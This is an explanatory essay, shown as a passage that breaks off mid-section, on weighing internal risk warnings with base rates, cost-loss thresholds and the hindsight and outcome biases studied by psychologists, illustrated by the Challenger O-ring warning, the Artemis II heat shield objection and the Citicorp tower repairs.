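# Telling credible internal risk warnings from alarmism before the facts are in

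## What makes a warning credible before anyone knows the outcome

Organisations that fly spacecraft, approve medicines, audit accounts or train AI systems often have to decide whether to go ahead while some of their own people object. Typically a few engineers, reviewers or researchers believe the work is dangerous, most of their colleagues disagree, and a launch date or filing deadline falls before any test could settle the matter, if one ever could. Managers therefore have to judge the warning by who is objecting, what evidence they have, how specific the objection is, and how well the other side has answered it. Psychologists and forecasters have learned a good deal about how to weigh such evidence, but mostly in settings very different from internal dissent.

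An internal warning is a claim, made by someone with inside access or responsibility, that the organisation's work carries a serious and unaddressed risk. A lone warning is an internal warning that one person or a small minority holds against the organisation's prevailing judgement. The next three terms depend on what happens later. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that later evidence shows was absent or far smaller than claimed. A missed warning is a correct warning that nobody acted on in time. A heeded warning is one that the organisation acted on in time to prevent the predicted harm.

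Once people act on a warning, it is hard to tell whether the warning was right. If a company delays a launch to replace a part and then flies without incident, the successful flight doesn't show whether the old part would have failed. Someone has to examine the old part to find out, and often nobody does.

A warning can be well founded without coming true, as long as the evidence available at the time justified the degree of concern. Someone who puts the chance of failure at one in five expects success four times out of five, so a success is little evidence against the estimate. A colleague who objects to every launch will eventually object to one that fails, but that doesn't show the objection was well founded. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, made the same distinction for decisions in general, arguing that information that arrives only after a decision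 has no direct bearing on how good the decision was. Their one exception was that a judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew may reasonably treat a bad outcome as a hint that the decision was bad. A better record of what people knew at the time therefore makes the outcome less useful for judging the warning.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Suppose an organisation receives 100 internal warnings, of which 10 are right. Suppose too that some feature, such as a written prediction of exactly which part will fail, appears in 60% of the right warnings and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 6 right warnings and 18 wrong ones have the feature, while 4 right warnings and 72 wrong ones lack it.

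| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 6 | 18 | 24 | 25% |
| Feature absent | 4 | 72 | 76 | about 5% |
| All warnings | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |

The base rate is the share of all warnings of a given kind that turn out to be right, here 10%. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a feature is in right warnings than in wrong ones, here 60% divided by 20%, or 3. The two are easiest to combine as odds. A base rate of 10% means the odds that a warning is right are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Finding the feature multiplies those odds by 3, giving 3 to 9, or a one in four chance that the warning is right. Not finding it halves the original odds to 1 to 18, because 40% of right warnings lack the feature, compared with 80% of wrong ones.

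If 10 in 100 warnings are right, and a feature is three times as common among right warnings as among wrong ones, three out of four warnings with that feature will still be wrong. How much the feature helps depends heavily on the base rate. If only one warning in 100 were right, the feature would raise the chance to about 3%; if 40 in 100 were right, it would raise it to 67%. Experienced managers in two departments could therefore reach opposite views of the same kind of memo, and both be correct about their own department.

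Features can also reinforce each other. In the example, a second feature with a ratio of 3 would bring the odds to 9 to 9, an even chance, if it appears independently of the first both among right warnings and among wrong ones. Real features are rarely that independent. An engineer who has test data can usually also name the part, so counting both features at full value counts much of the same evidence twice.

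The person warning and the colleagues who disagree can say how sure they are, but their answers need discounting and can't replace this arithmetic. *Expert Judgment in Early Warnings of Mass Violence* (Tetlock, 2011), a memo by the psychologist Philip Tetlock for a seminar at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, summarises 27,000 probability judgements that experts had made about political and economic events. When the experts were 90% confident, the event happened about 68% of the time. When they gave it only a 10% chance, it still happened about 30% of the time. Tetlock added that experts do especially badly on rare and high-stakes events, and tend to exaggerate the ones they want others to worry about.

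That last tendency is a reason to doubt people who warn, but the 30% figure is as much a reason to doubt colleagues who assure everyone that nothing will go wrong. Political experts were among the worst calibrated groups researchers had studied, though, and weather forecasters were among the exceptions, so an engineer with years of feedback from test stands may well do better than these figures. Tetlock proposed dividing the labour. Subject experts would name comparable past situations, which supply a base rate, and signposts, meaning observable signs that should change a reasonable person's mind. Other specialists would turn these into a probability.

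### When to act on a warning that is probably wrong

Whether to act on a warning depends on the costs as well as the probability that the warning is right. Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting would avert, and *p* the probability that the warning is right. Acting costs *C* whether or not the warning is right, while ignoring it costs *pL* on average. Acting therefore costs less on average when *C* is less than *pL*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. This ratio is called the action threshold. If an accident would cost 20 times as much as the delay needed to prevent it, the threshold is 5%. A manager who thinks the warning has a 90% chance of being wrong should still delay, because the remaining 10% is above the threshold.

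Weather forecasters have long used the same rule. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which a user should take whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%. American courts often judge negligence by a similar formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand: a defendant may be liable for skipping a precaution if its burden was smaller than the injury multiplied by the injury's probability (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*).

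The table applies the rule to the 100 warnings above. It shows the total cost of three policies when an accident costs 20 and acting costs either 1 or 2.

| Policy | Acting costs 1 | Acting costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore every warning | 200 | 200 |
| Act on every warning | 100 | 200 |
| Act only on the 24 with the feature | 104 | 128 |

Knowing which warnings are more credible is useful only if it would change someone's decision. With the threshold for acting at 5%, it wouldn't, because even warnings without the feature are right slightly more than 5% of the time, and the cheapest policy is to act on all of them. Doubling the cost of acting raises the threshold to 10%, which falls between the accuracy rates of warnings with and without the feature, so sorting them then saves a great deal.

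A good policy can therefore produce many false alarms. At a threshold of 5%, acting is justified with up to 19 false alarms for every correct warning. Nesse (2018) made this argument in *The smoke detector principle* about the body's defences, such as pain, vomiting and anxiety. These responses do little harm compared with what they guard against, so a well-regulated system will often trigger them when there is no threat. Nesse also noted that better information can reduce false alarms without reducing safety. A feature with a high likelihood ratio gives an organisation such information.

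The formula is easy to misapply. There is usually more than one way to act on a warning, and spending a day re-reading test data has a far lower threshold than cancelling a product. Suppose an inspection costs 0.1 and would catch a real fault half the time. If there is a fault, the inspection averts about 10 of the 20 in losses on average, so it is worth ordering when the probability of a fault is about 1%. False alarms may also do harm beyond the delay, because people stop listening. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, added a compliance rate to the weather model, the fraction of warnings that people obey. If each false alarm lowers that fraction, the threshold for raising the next one should rise. The possibility of a ruinous loss is a reason to lower the threshold, because an average treats twenty small losses and one ruinous loss as equal, and few organisations would. Stephenson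 (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, therefore considered the spread and extremes of losses as well as the average.

Whether a warning is right and whether to act on it are separate questions, and a meeting that confuses them will go wrong in predictable ways. An engineer who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster hears a demand for proof that it will happen, cannot supply it, and appears to have lost the argument. Two colleagues who agree on the 10% may quarrel about the evidence when they actually disagree about the consequences of a delay. A warning can also be very probably right and deserve no action, if the harm is smaller than the cost of preventing it. A false alarm does not by itself show that the organisation was wrong to act on the warning.

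### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

People find these distinctions hard to keep once they know how things turned out. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was once it has happened. The classic demonstration dates from 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted it as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Baruch Fischhoff gave students at Israeli universities a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group got no further information. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had occurred, which was false for three of those groups. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

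English-speaking students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Falsely reporting a Gurkha victory raised the average probability of that outcome from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment. In all 24, people rated the reported outcome as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reporting an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds.

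Telling people to disregard what they knew barely helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and they still rated it 9.2 points more probable on average than students who hadn't been told. A third group, asked to guess how uninformed students had answered, overestimated the probability those students gave by 8.7 points. An investigator who sincerely tries to imagine what managers could have known before an accident may therefore overestimate what they could have foreseen.

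Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, reported one of the failures and concluded that the original study had low replicability. But a 2012 review, also called *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 papers that feature the effect, in fields from labour disputes to medical diagnosis. The bias is probably real, but Fischhoff's percentages are a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

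Outcome bias is a different error, in which people judge the same decision as better or worse depending on how it turned out, even when they know what the odds were beforehand. Baron and Hershey asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. When the operation succeeded, the average rating was 0.85. When the man died, it was −0.05. Seven of the eight students the researchers asked said outcomes should not count in such ratings, but those seven still showed the bias.

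The original sample of 20 was tiny, but the result has held up well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, showing each only one outcome, and found a larger effect than the original. The effect appeared even among participants who said outcomes should not affect the rating.

Both biases affect people who warn of risks. Kamin and Rachlinski tested what amounts to an internal warning. Their 76 Stanford students listened to a half-hour recording about a city that had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch a new drawbridge through the winter. An engineer from the city's own disaster commission testified that ice, debris or loose boats could lodge under the bridge and cause a flood. The commission's chairman then argued the other side and called the engineer "overzealous". The operator would cost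 $100,000 a year and a flood about $1 million, so the researchers told the students to favour the precaution if they put the yearly chance of a preventable flood above 10%.

Of the students who heard the testimony as a planning hearing, 24% would have hired the operator. Others heard nearly identical testimony as a trial after a flood, and 57% of them held that the city should have hired one. The judge also warned half of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have gone differently. This made almost no difference, with 56% of them finding against the city, compared with 58% of the rest.

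The study used few students, and a trial invites people to assign blame in a way that a planning hearing does not. But professional judges seem to show hindsight bias too. In a study summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, judges who knew of the harm thought it more foreseeable and were more willing to find negligence than judges who did not. Kamin and Rachlinski also raised the possibility that some of the error comes from people underrating dangers that have not yet materialised. Nobody knows the true chance of a flood in their scenario, so we cannot tell from the gap between 24% and 57% which group was closer to it.

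An engineer who warned of a flood looks vindicated once the water rises. Reasonable concerns that turn up nothing are likely to be far more common, and auditing researchers have studied how the people who raise them are judged. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) examined how supervisors rate junior auditors who follow up an inconsistency in a client's accounts. Those who uncovered a misstatement earned good evaluations. Those who did the same justified checking but found an innocent explanation earned significantly lower ones. IFAC, the international accountants' federation, noted in its summary that this happened even when the supervisor had approved the checking. A follow-up, *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues, 2019), found the penalty again and tried unsuccessfully to reduce it.

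Rewarding people for well-founded false alarms can backfire, according to three experiments by Joseph Brazel and two co-authors that Shipman (2021) reported. Auditors who were rewarded for justified checking that had found nothing could become less sceptical on later tasks, including tasks with red flags. The researchers' explanation was that the auditors felt the reward was an unexpected gain and became cautious about risking it. Still, staff who see colleagues marked down for reasonable concerns have a motive to keep their own quiet, so the warnings that reach management may be unrepresentative of the worries people have.

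### Why famous cases mislead

Nearly all of the best-known internal warnings went unheeded. They became known because a disaster followed and someone then searched the files for people who had foreseen it. As Baron and Hershey remarked, governments do not usually appoint commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well. People write few histories of false alarms, and not many more of warnings that were heeded.

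It is therefore very easy to learn the wrong lesson from such cases. Suppose that, in the example of 100 warnings, nine of the ten people who were right had raised their concern repeatedly and in writing. Someone who read ten disaster histories would find this trait in nine of them and might well take it for a mark of credibility. But if 81 of the 90 people who were wrong had done the same, the likelihood ratio is 1, and persistence doesn't help distinguish the right warnings from the wrong ones. Disaster histories show how common a trait is among people who were right (the 60% in the original example), but not how common it is among people who were wrong (the 20%). Reading more of them doesn't provide the second figure, because each new disaster adds another person who was right.

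Hindsight also affects what gets into each history. Fischhoff's students rated how relevant each fact in the account had been, on a seven-point scale. Hebrew-speaking students gave the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.78 if they had been told the British won, and 4.11 if they had been told the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff quoted the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who had studied the American failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Before the event, it competes with signals that point elsewhere, and accident investigators have little reason to describe those at length. A memo that seems unmistakable in their report may have been one of dozens written in the same tone.

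Famous cases can still show how a correct warning gets lost and what a well-argued one looks like on paper, but learning which features separate right warnings from wrong ones requires examples of both. There are two practical ways to find the wrong ones. The first is to compare several warnings from the same organisation or person. NASA, for example, faced objections over its O-ring seals before the Challenger launch in 1986 and over a heat shield in 2026, and a single drug safety reviewer raised alarms about seven medicines. Such comparisons keep the institution, or the temperament and training of the person warning, roughly constant, but the cases are few and somebody still had to find them interesting enough to write down. The second way is to use channels that record every warning filed, including the dull ones. These records come closest to giving a real base rate, but they mostly show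 whether an investigation substantiated a warning, meaning that it found evidence to support it, and an investigation can be wrong too. The cases that follow use both approaches.

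## NASA's O-ring warning of 1986 and heat shield warning of 2026

Before launching Challenger in January 1986 and Artemis II in 2026, NASA had to decide whether to fly a crew on hardware that had come back damaged from earlier flights. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger in unusually cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and seven people died when a booster joint failed. In 2026 Charles Camarda, a former NASA engineer and astronaut, objected to sending a crew around the Moon with the Artemis II capsule's heat shield. NASA flew the mission, and all four astronauts came home safely.

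### What Thiokol's engineers knew

Each booster was a stack of segments, and two rubber O-rings at every joint kept the hot gas inside. When the motor ignited, the rising pressure bent the joint open slightly, and the primary ring had to press into the gap within a fraction of a second. The secondary ring was meant to be a backup, but from December 1982 NASA classed the seal as Criticality 1, its term for a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew.

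Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that, as far as he knew, nobody had expected hot gas to erode the O-rings. When it did, NASA set limits on acceptable erosion. Mulloy agreed under questioning that NASA had kept flying when erosion exceeded those limits, on the grounds that some margin remained. He put the margin at a factor of two and a half, because a test ring had sealed with 125 thousandths of an inch missing and the worst erosion in flight had been 53 thousandths. An investigator reminded him that earlier flight reviews had compared a predicted worst case of 90 thousandths with a limit of 95, a margin of about 5%.

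In July 1985, after a primary ring had failed in a nozzle joint, NASA made the problem a formal bar to launching. Mulloy waived the bar six times in a row, and the senior officials who approved launches did not know it existed. That summer Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals at Thiokol, warned his managers that they risked losing a flight and the launch pad. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a progress report with the word "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the repair. By December Ebeling was telling colleagues that Thiokol should stop shipping motors. He admitted to the Commission that he had not told the right people. He also said he opposed round seals in rocket motors generally, so a manager could easily have assumed he would object regardless of the data.

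Thiokol's official messages were much calmer. In August 1985 managers from Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the shuttle was safe to fly as long as the joints passed a leak check and met a few other conditions. In December Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster motor project, asked NASA in writing to close the O-ring problem, although the repair was far from finished. A few weeks later he would argue against the launch. Brian Russell, the engineer who had drafted the reasons for closing the problem, said he had been asked to. NASA staff then mistakenly marked the problem as closed, and it never came up at the final readiness review. An official who relied on the formal paperwork in January 1986 would have seen no sign of alarm.

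### How Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation

On 27 January Ebeling heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The coldest previous launch had been in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) by Thiokol's calculation. On the evening of the 27th, Thiokol's engineers in Utah joined a conference call with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida.

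Boisjoly explained that cold rubber is harder, and said pushing it into the gap would be like shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Cold would also thicken the grease, so the primary ring would take longer to seal. If it took too long, the joint would already have opened and the secondary ring might not seal either. He had inspected the boosters from the January 1985 flight. Gas had got past the primary ring and blackened the grease behind it, over an arc of 80 degrees on one booster and 110 degrees on the other. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented the recommendation to wait until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer.

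Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse. Asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying since October to get data on how cold rubber springs back. Mulloy had some evidence on his side. In two tests at 30°F, a ring had sealed quickly enough, though in a test fixture and not in a real joint. He objected that NASA had no temperature limit for the joint, had flown 24 times without one, and might have to wait until April to launch if it adopted one now. George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

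Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. About ten engineers were in the room, and Boisjoly testified that none of them spoke in favour of launching. He and Thompson kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After a final review among four managers, Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. The managers reasoned that the primary ring could lose three times as much material as on the worst previous flight, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. They were therefore relying on the secondary ring as a backup, although NASA had classified the joint as having none.

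By then the burden of proof had shifted to the people objecting. Contractors normally had to convince NASA that their hardware was ready, but Lund told the Commission that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he noticed the change only days later. The engineers could not have proved this. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, observed that five of the joints held even on the day of the accident, so anyone who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong. The engineers had good reason to think that the danger was higher than usual and that nobody knew by how much. A short delay would have done little harm, and that afternoon Thiokol had first suggested waiting until noon or later the next day.

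When NASA's managers asked whether anyone on the call disagreed with the new recommendation, nobody spoke. McDonald, who was with them in Florida, kept objecting after the call ended. Later that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about the weather facing the booster recovery ships, and did not mention the O-rings. Four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

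The launch director testified that he would have stopped the countdown had he known about the 53°F recommendation. But he had already heard a week of evidence about the accident, so hindsight may have made the choice look easier than it would have been. Hardy's statement is better evidence because he made it before anyone knew the outcome. If Thiokol's managers had held to their engineers' advice, NASA would probably have waited.

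### What the temperature record could have shown

During the call, the managers compared the flights with O-ring damage, which had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. They left out the flights with no damage, and the results looked very different when the Commission included them.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without | Share damaged |
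|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 | 15% |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. Choosing where to divide the flights after seeing the data exaggerates the pattern somewhat, but the engineers also had a physical reason to expect it. The managers had looked only at the damaged flights, which is the same mistake as studying only disasters.

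Statisticians later used the 23 earlier launches with usable data to estimate the risk at 31°F, the temperature when Challenger took off. They put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at at least 13%, compared with at least 2% at 60°F. Using the lower figures, waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points, so it was worth doing unless the delay would have been more than a ninth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. The estimate is shaky, because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any earlier flight and the statisticians already knew which part had failed.

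If the risk really was about 13%, Challenger had roughly a seven in eight chance of surviving the cold launch. If it had survived, Boisjoly would probably have looked like an alarmist the next day.

Edward Tufte, a specialist in data visualisation, later replotted the data to show the link with temperature clearly, and criticised the engineers' charts. A column on the software design site AskTog reproduced his version and argued that it would have removed all doubt and saved the crew. Boisjoly and others rejected the criticism, replying that the engineers had asked for the data they needed to explain the January 1985 leak and had not received it, and that the forecast temperature was far outside the range in which the shuttle had flown.

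AskTog's claim goes too far. The engineers had already advised against launching, and every damaged flight on Tufte's chart had returned safely. But data from the undamaged flights would have answered the objection about the 75°F flight much better than the photographs of blackened grease that Boisjoly had to argue from without it.

### Camarda's objection to the Artemis II heat shield

Orion, the capsule that carries Artemis crews, has a heat shield made of Avcoat blocks, which char and wear away as they heat up during re-entry. The first Artemis mission flew without a crew in 2022, and its shield came back with pieces missing in more than 100 places, though instruments showed that the cabin had stayed at a safe temperature. NASA's Office of Inspector General reported in *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) that some of the bolts connecting the capsule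 to the module behind it had also melted and eroded unexpectedly, and engineers had to modify them.

After more than 100 tests and a review by an independent team, NASA (2024) announced that gas had been trapped inside the Avcoat. Hot Avcoat gives off gas, which normally escapes through the charred surface. Artemis I had made a skip entry, dipping into the atmosphere and rising again before its final descent. During this manoeuvre, gas built up in parts of the shield that were not porous enough, until the pressure cracked the material. *Artemis II's last test* (Krishna, 2026), in National Geographic, reported that the more porous parts of the same shield had not lost material in the same way, which supported the explanation.

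The shield for Artemis II was already attached to the capsule, and it was even less porous than the first. Replacing it would have delayed the mission by more than a year, according to Gioino (2026) in *‘It’s 13 minutes of things that have to go right’*. NASA decided to keep it and shorten the skip. The new path was meant to give gas less opportunity to build up. It was also meant to cut the time at high temperature from 20 minutes to 13, according to Marín (2026) in *Artemisa II*.

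Camarda had spent years researching heat shields and had flown on the first shuttle mission after Columbia was lost in 2003. He had left NASA, but in January 2026 the agency invited him to review its investigation, which gave him inside access to the evidence. He came away unconvinced and wrote an open letter to the NASA administrator, Jared Isaacman. Camarda argued that NASA had no validated model combining all the physics involved, so it did not really understand why the first shield had cracked and could not predict what the second would do on a different path. He wanted more outside researchers to examine the problem, and blamed the same culture he held responsible for the shuttle disasters and the recent trouble with Boeing's Starliner capsule.

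Camarda objected specifically to the software that NASA used to predict cracks. According to the space news site Behind the Black, he complained that it was not based on physics and that its estimates of how easily gas could pass through the material varied more than a thousandfold. The Space Review reported that Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official, had blamed a long chain of small errors for the agency's "inability to predict this in ground tests". Camarda therefore had good reason to be wary of new predictions based on ground tests.

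Danny Olivas, another former astronaut and engineer, took part in the same review and had started with similar concerns. Krishna reported that Olivas thought Camarda was entirely right that NASA lacked a complete picture of the physics. But an analysis of the worst case persuaded Olivas that NASA could fly safely without one, which Camarda disputed. NASA calculated that if a whole block of Avcoat came off, heat would reach deeper into the capsule, but the carbon-fibre structure would hold and the crew would survive. Olivas had been allowed to look at anything he wanted and had independent tests carried out.

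Others expected success but still thought the risk was too high. Pope, an outside expert, told Scientific American that the mission would probably end well, and put the chance of a heat shield failure between one in five and one in 50.

### The result after splashdown

The day before the capsule returned, Krishna published a prediction by Howard Hu, the Orion programme manager, that the heat shield would lose some charred material, but much less than on Artemis I. The capsule splashed down on 10 April 2026. Ten days later NASA reported far fewer and much smaller damaged areas than on Artemis I.

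People on social media noticed what looked like a large missing chunk in the first photographs of the Artemis 2 heat shield, but a clearer picture showed a discoloured patch where the shield had behaved as engineers expected, according to Gizmodo's *So How Did Artemis 2’s Heat Shield Hold Up?*. The space analyst Ken Kremer told WFTV (2026) that even a good photograph was "not sufficient" without X-rays and physical measurements.

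On 15 October NASA (2026) published a fuller analysis and concluded that the shield had performed as expected. Engineers found nine places where it had lost charred material, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and estimated that cracking and material loss were both about a tenth of what they had been on that flight. Marín added that the wear around the separation bolts had not happened again. Teams are still taking samples and comparing laser scans from before and after the flight, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026).

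### What one safe flight proves

A safe return by itself proves very little. Suppose that before the flight someone thought it equally likely that the chance of losing the crew was 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. A safe flight had a 90% chance of happening under the first estimate and a 99% chance under the second. The probability that the higher estimate is correct therefore becomes

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) = 0.476,

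so it falls from 50% to about 48%. With the two ends of Pope's range, 1 in 5 and 1 in 50, it falls to 45%.

A disaster would have been far more informative. In either pair, it is ten times as likely under the higher estimate, so it would have raised that estimate's probability from 50% to 91%. One accident can therefore be strong evidence that the person who predicted it judged the risk correctly.

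Repeated successes build evidence of safety slowly. After 24 safe flights, the shuttle's total before the Challenger accident, the 1 in 10 estimate would still have a probability of about 9%. That calculation assumes that every flight faces the same risk. All the earlier shuttle flights had taken off with their joints at 53°F or warmer, so they were much weaker evidence about a launch at 31°F than Mulloy's appeal to them implied.

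The measured fall in damage is stronger evidence, because NASA's explanation predicted it in advance. But less time at high temperature might have reduced the damage even if NASA was wrong about the trapped gas, so the evidence is less convincing than if a large fall had been very unlikely under every other explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that a large fall had an 80% chance if NASA's explanation was right and a 40% chance if it was wrong. The likelihood ratio would be 2, which would raise the explanation's probability from 50% to 67%. The safe return in the earlier example had a ratio of only 1.1 in favour of the lower risk.

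Measurements of damage show how close a flight came to failing, which a record of successes and failures does not. NASA had such measurements before Challenger, and they were much more worrying than its record of 24 safe landings.

Camarda's warning about this flight now looks like a false alarm. He had called the plan "playing Russian roulette". A safe return alone doesn't disprove that, since a player survives five times out of six, but the comparison is hard to reconcile with how little material the shield lost. His criticism of NASA's physics has held up better, since Olivas accepted it and the flight did not supply the missing understanding. Artemis II also didn't show that the old design would be safe on every route home. NASA said in 2024 that crews returning from lunar landings would need the skip entry, and it has changed how it makes the shields for those missions so that gas can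 escape more evenly.

### What managers could have seen beforehand

The two warnings had much in common. Boisjoly and Camarda were both experts on the part they were worried about, and both described a physical mechanism, pointed to damage from earlier flights and kept objecting after others had given in. A manager could not have used any of these features to decide which of them to believe. Differences between the warnings are easy to find once you know how the flights ended, but two cases are far too few to estimate a likelihood ratio.

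The responses to the two warnings differed much more. Boisjoly and Thompson had spent months trying to get data, and on the night of the call NASA's managers held the lack of it against them. Camarda's concerns came after more than 100 tests, and a reviewer who had shared his concerns had been able to order his own tests and had changed his mind. When warned that both O-rings might fail, Thiokol's managers said that the second would work if the first did not. NASA's reply in 2026 was an analysis of what would happen if part of the heat shield came off altogether. That analysis could have been wrong, but it addressed the failure the critics feared.

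The proposed flights also differed in whether they moved toward or away from the conditions linked to earlier damage. Challenger was about to launch in colder weather than any shuttle before it, and O-ring damage had been worst on the coldest flights. NASA changed Artemis II's path to reduce the conditions it blamed for the earlier heat shield damage, although the new shield was less porous, which made that damage more likely.

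Acting on the two warnings would also have meant very different delays. Thiokol's engineers asked for a delay until the weather warmed up, whereas a new heat shield would have taken more than a year. Even if the two warnings had been equally likely to be right, NASA would have had a much stronger case for acting on the one in 1986.

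## Warnings that were acted on: the Citicorp tower and the Starliner capsule

If NASA had waited for warmer weather in January 1986, Challenger would probably have flown safely, and nobody would have known whether the joints would have failed in the cold. Only later analysis or testing can show whether a heeded warning was right. Engineers have done some of that analysis and testing for the Citicorp tower in New York, whose designer had it reinforced in secret, and for Boeing's Starliner capsule, which NASA brought home without its crew.

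### Why LeMessurier thought the tower could fall

Citicorp Center is a 59-storey tower in Manhattan, finished in 1977. A church owned one corner of the site, so the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, stood the tower on four nine-storey columns at the middle of its sides instead of its corners. Diagonal steel braces behind the façade carry the force of the wind down to the columns.

*The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), the New Yorker article that made the story public, reports that a student phoned LeMessurier in June 1978 to say that a professor thought the columns were in the wrong place. A second student, Diane Hartley, had also raised questions about the design but never spoke to him, according to *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, ENR's review of a 2025 book on the case. LeMessurier assured the caller that the columns were well placed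 to resist diagonal winds. Then, out of curiosity, he checked how the braces would handle such winds, a check the city's building code did not require. He found that a diagonal wind would increase the strain in half the braces by 40%.

The figure matches simple geometry. A diagonal push of 100 equals two pushes of about 71 at right angles to each other, and a brace that resists both carries about 141.

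The braces could normally have taken the extra load. But LeMessurier had learned a few weeks earlier that his New York office had let the steel contractor bolt the joints instead of welding them. Wind pulls such a joint apart while the building's weight presses it together, so the bolts hold only the difference. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, the bolts hold 25. If the pull rises to 140, they must hold 65, which is 160% more. This is the increase LeMessurier calculated. His staff had considered only head-on winds when they chose the bolts. They had also classed the braces as trusses rather than columns, which exempted the joints from the usual safety factor.

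LeMessurier took his figures to Alan Davenport, a leading expert on wind who had tested a model of the tower at the University of Western Ontario. Davenport's team told him that the 40% figure was correct in theory and that vibration could make it worse. LeMessurier then checked the building joint by joint and concluded that the weakest joint was on the 30th floor, that its failure would bring down the tower, and that a storm strong enough to break it had a 1 in 16 chance of occurring in any year. A 410-ton concrete block near the roof, which slid to counteract swaying, would reduce the yearly chance of collapse to 1 in 55, but it needed electricity, which a storm could interrupt.

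LeMessurier told his insurers, the bank and the city. The lawyers called in Leslie Robertson, an engineer who had worked on the World Trade Center. Robertson said the problem was very serious if LeMessurier was right, and refused to count the sliding block as a safety device. From August, welders worked at night to cover more than 200 joints with steel plates. The bank announced that its engineers saw no danger, while Robertson and the Red Cross made plans to evacuate the neighbourhood. The welders had already reinforced the most critical joints when Hurricane Ella headed for New York on 1 September, but the storm turned out to sea.

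### What the later analysis found

Four researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, returned to the question four decades later in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019). They concluded that diagonal winds strain a tower of this kind less than head-on winds do. They could not get the original wind tunnel data, so they used measurements a Japanese university had published for a model with similar proportions. Sensors at 500 points on the model had recorded the pressure 1,000 times a second for 30 seconds, and the researchers used these readings to calculate how a 49-storey steel frame like Citicorp's would respond at each moment.

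A head-on wind also rocks a tower from side to side, because eddies peel away from its edges. In the calculation, this sideways force was about 12% stronger than the downwind force. When the wind struck a corner instead, the sideways force fell by about half and the downwind force by about a fifth. The peak load on the columns and braces fell by 20% to 30%, whereas LeMessurier had expected a 40% increase in the affected braces.

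The measurements came from a building standing alone in open country, without Citicorp's sloping top. Park and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell how neighbouring skyscrapers would change the result, and said only that a re-examination of the repairs "may be warranted". Dat Duthinh, one of the four, went further in the NIST blog post *Blown Away*. He wrote that if the tower had been safe in head-on winds, it would also have been safe in diagonal winds, whether the joints were bolted or welded, and reinforcing the braces would have been unnecessary.

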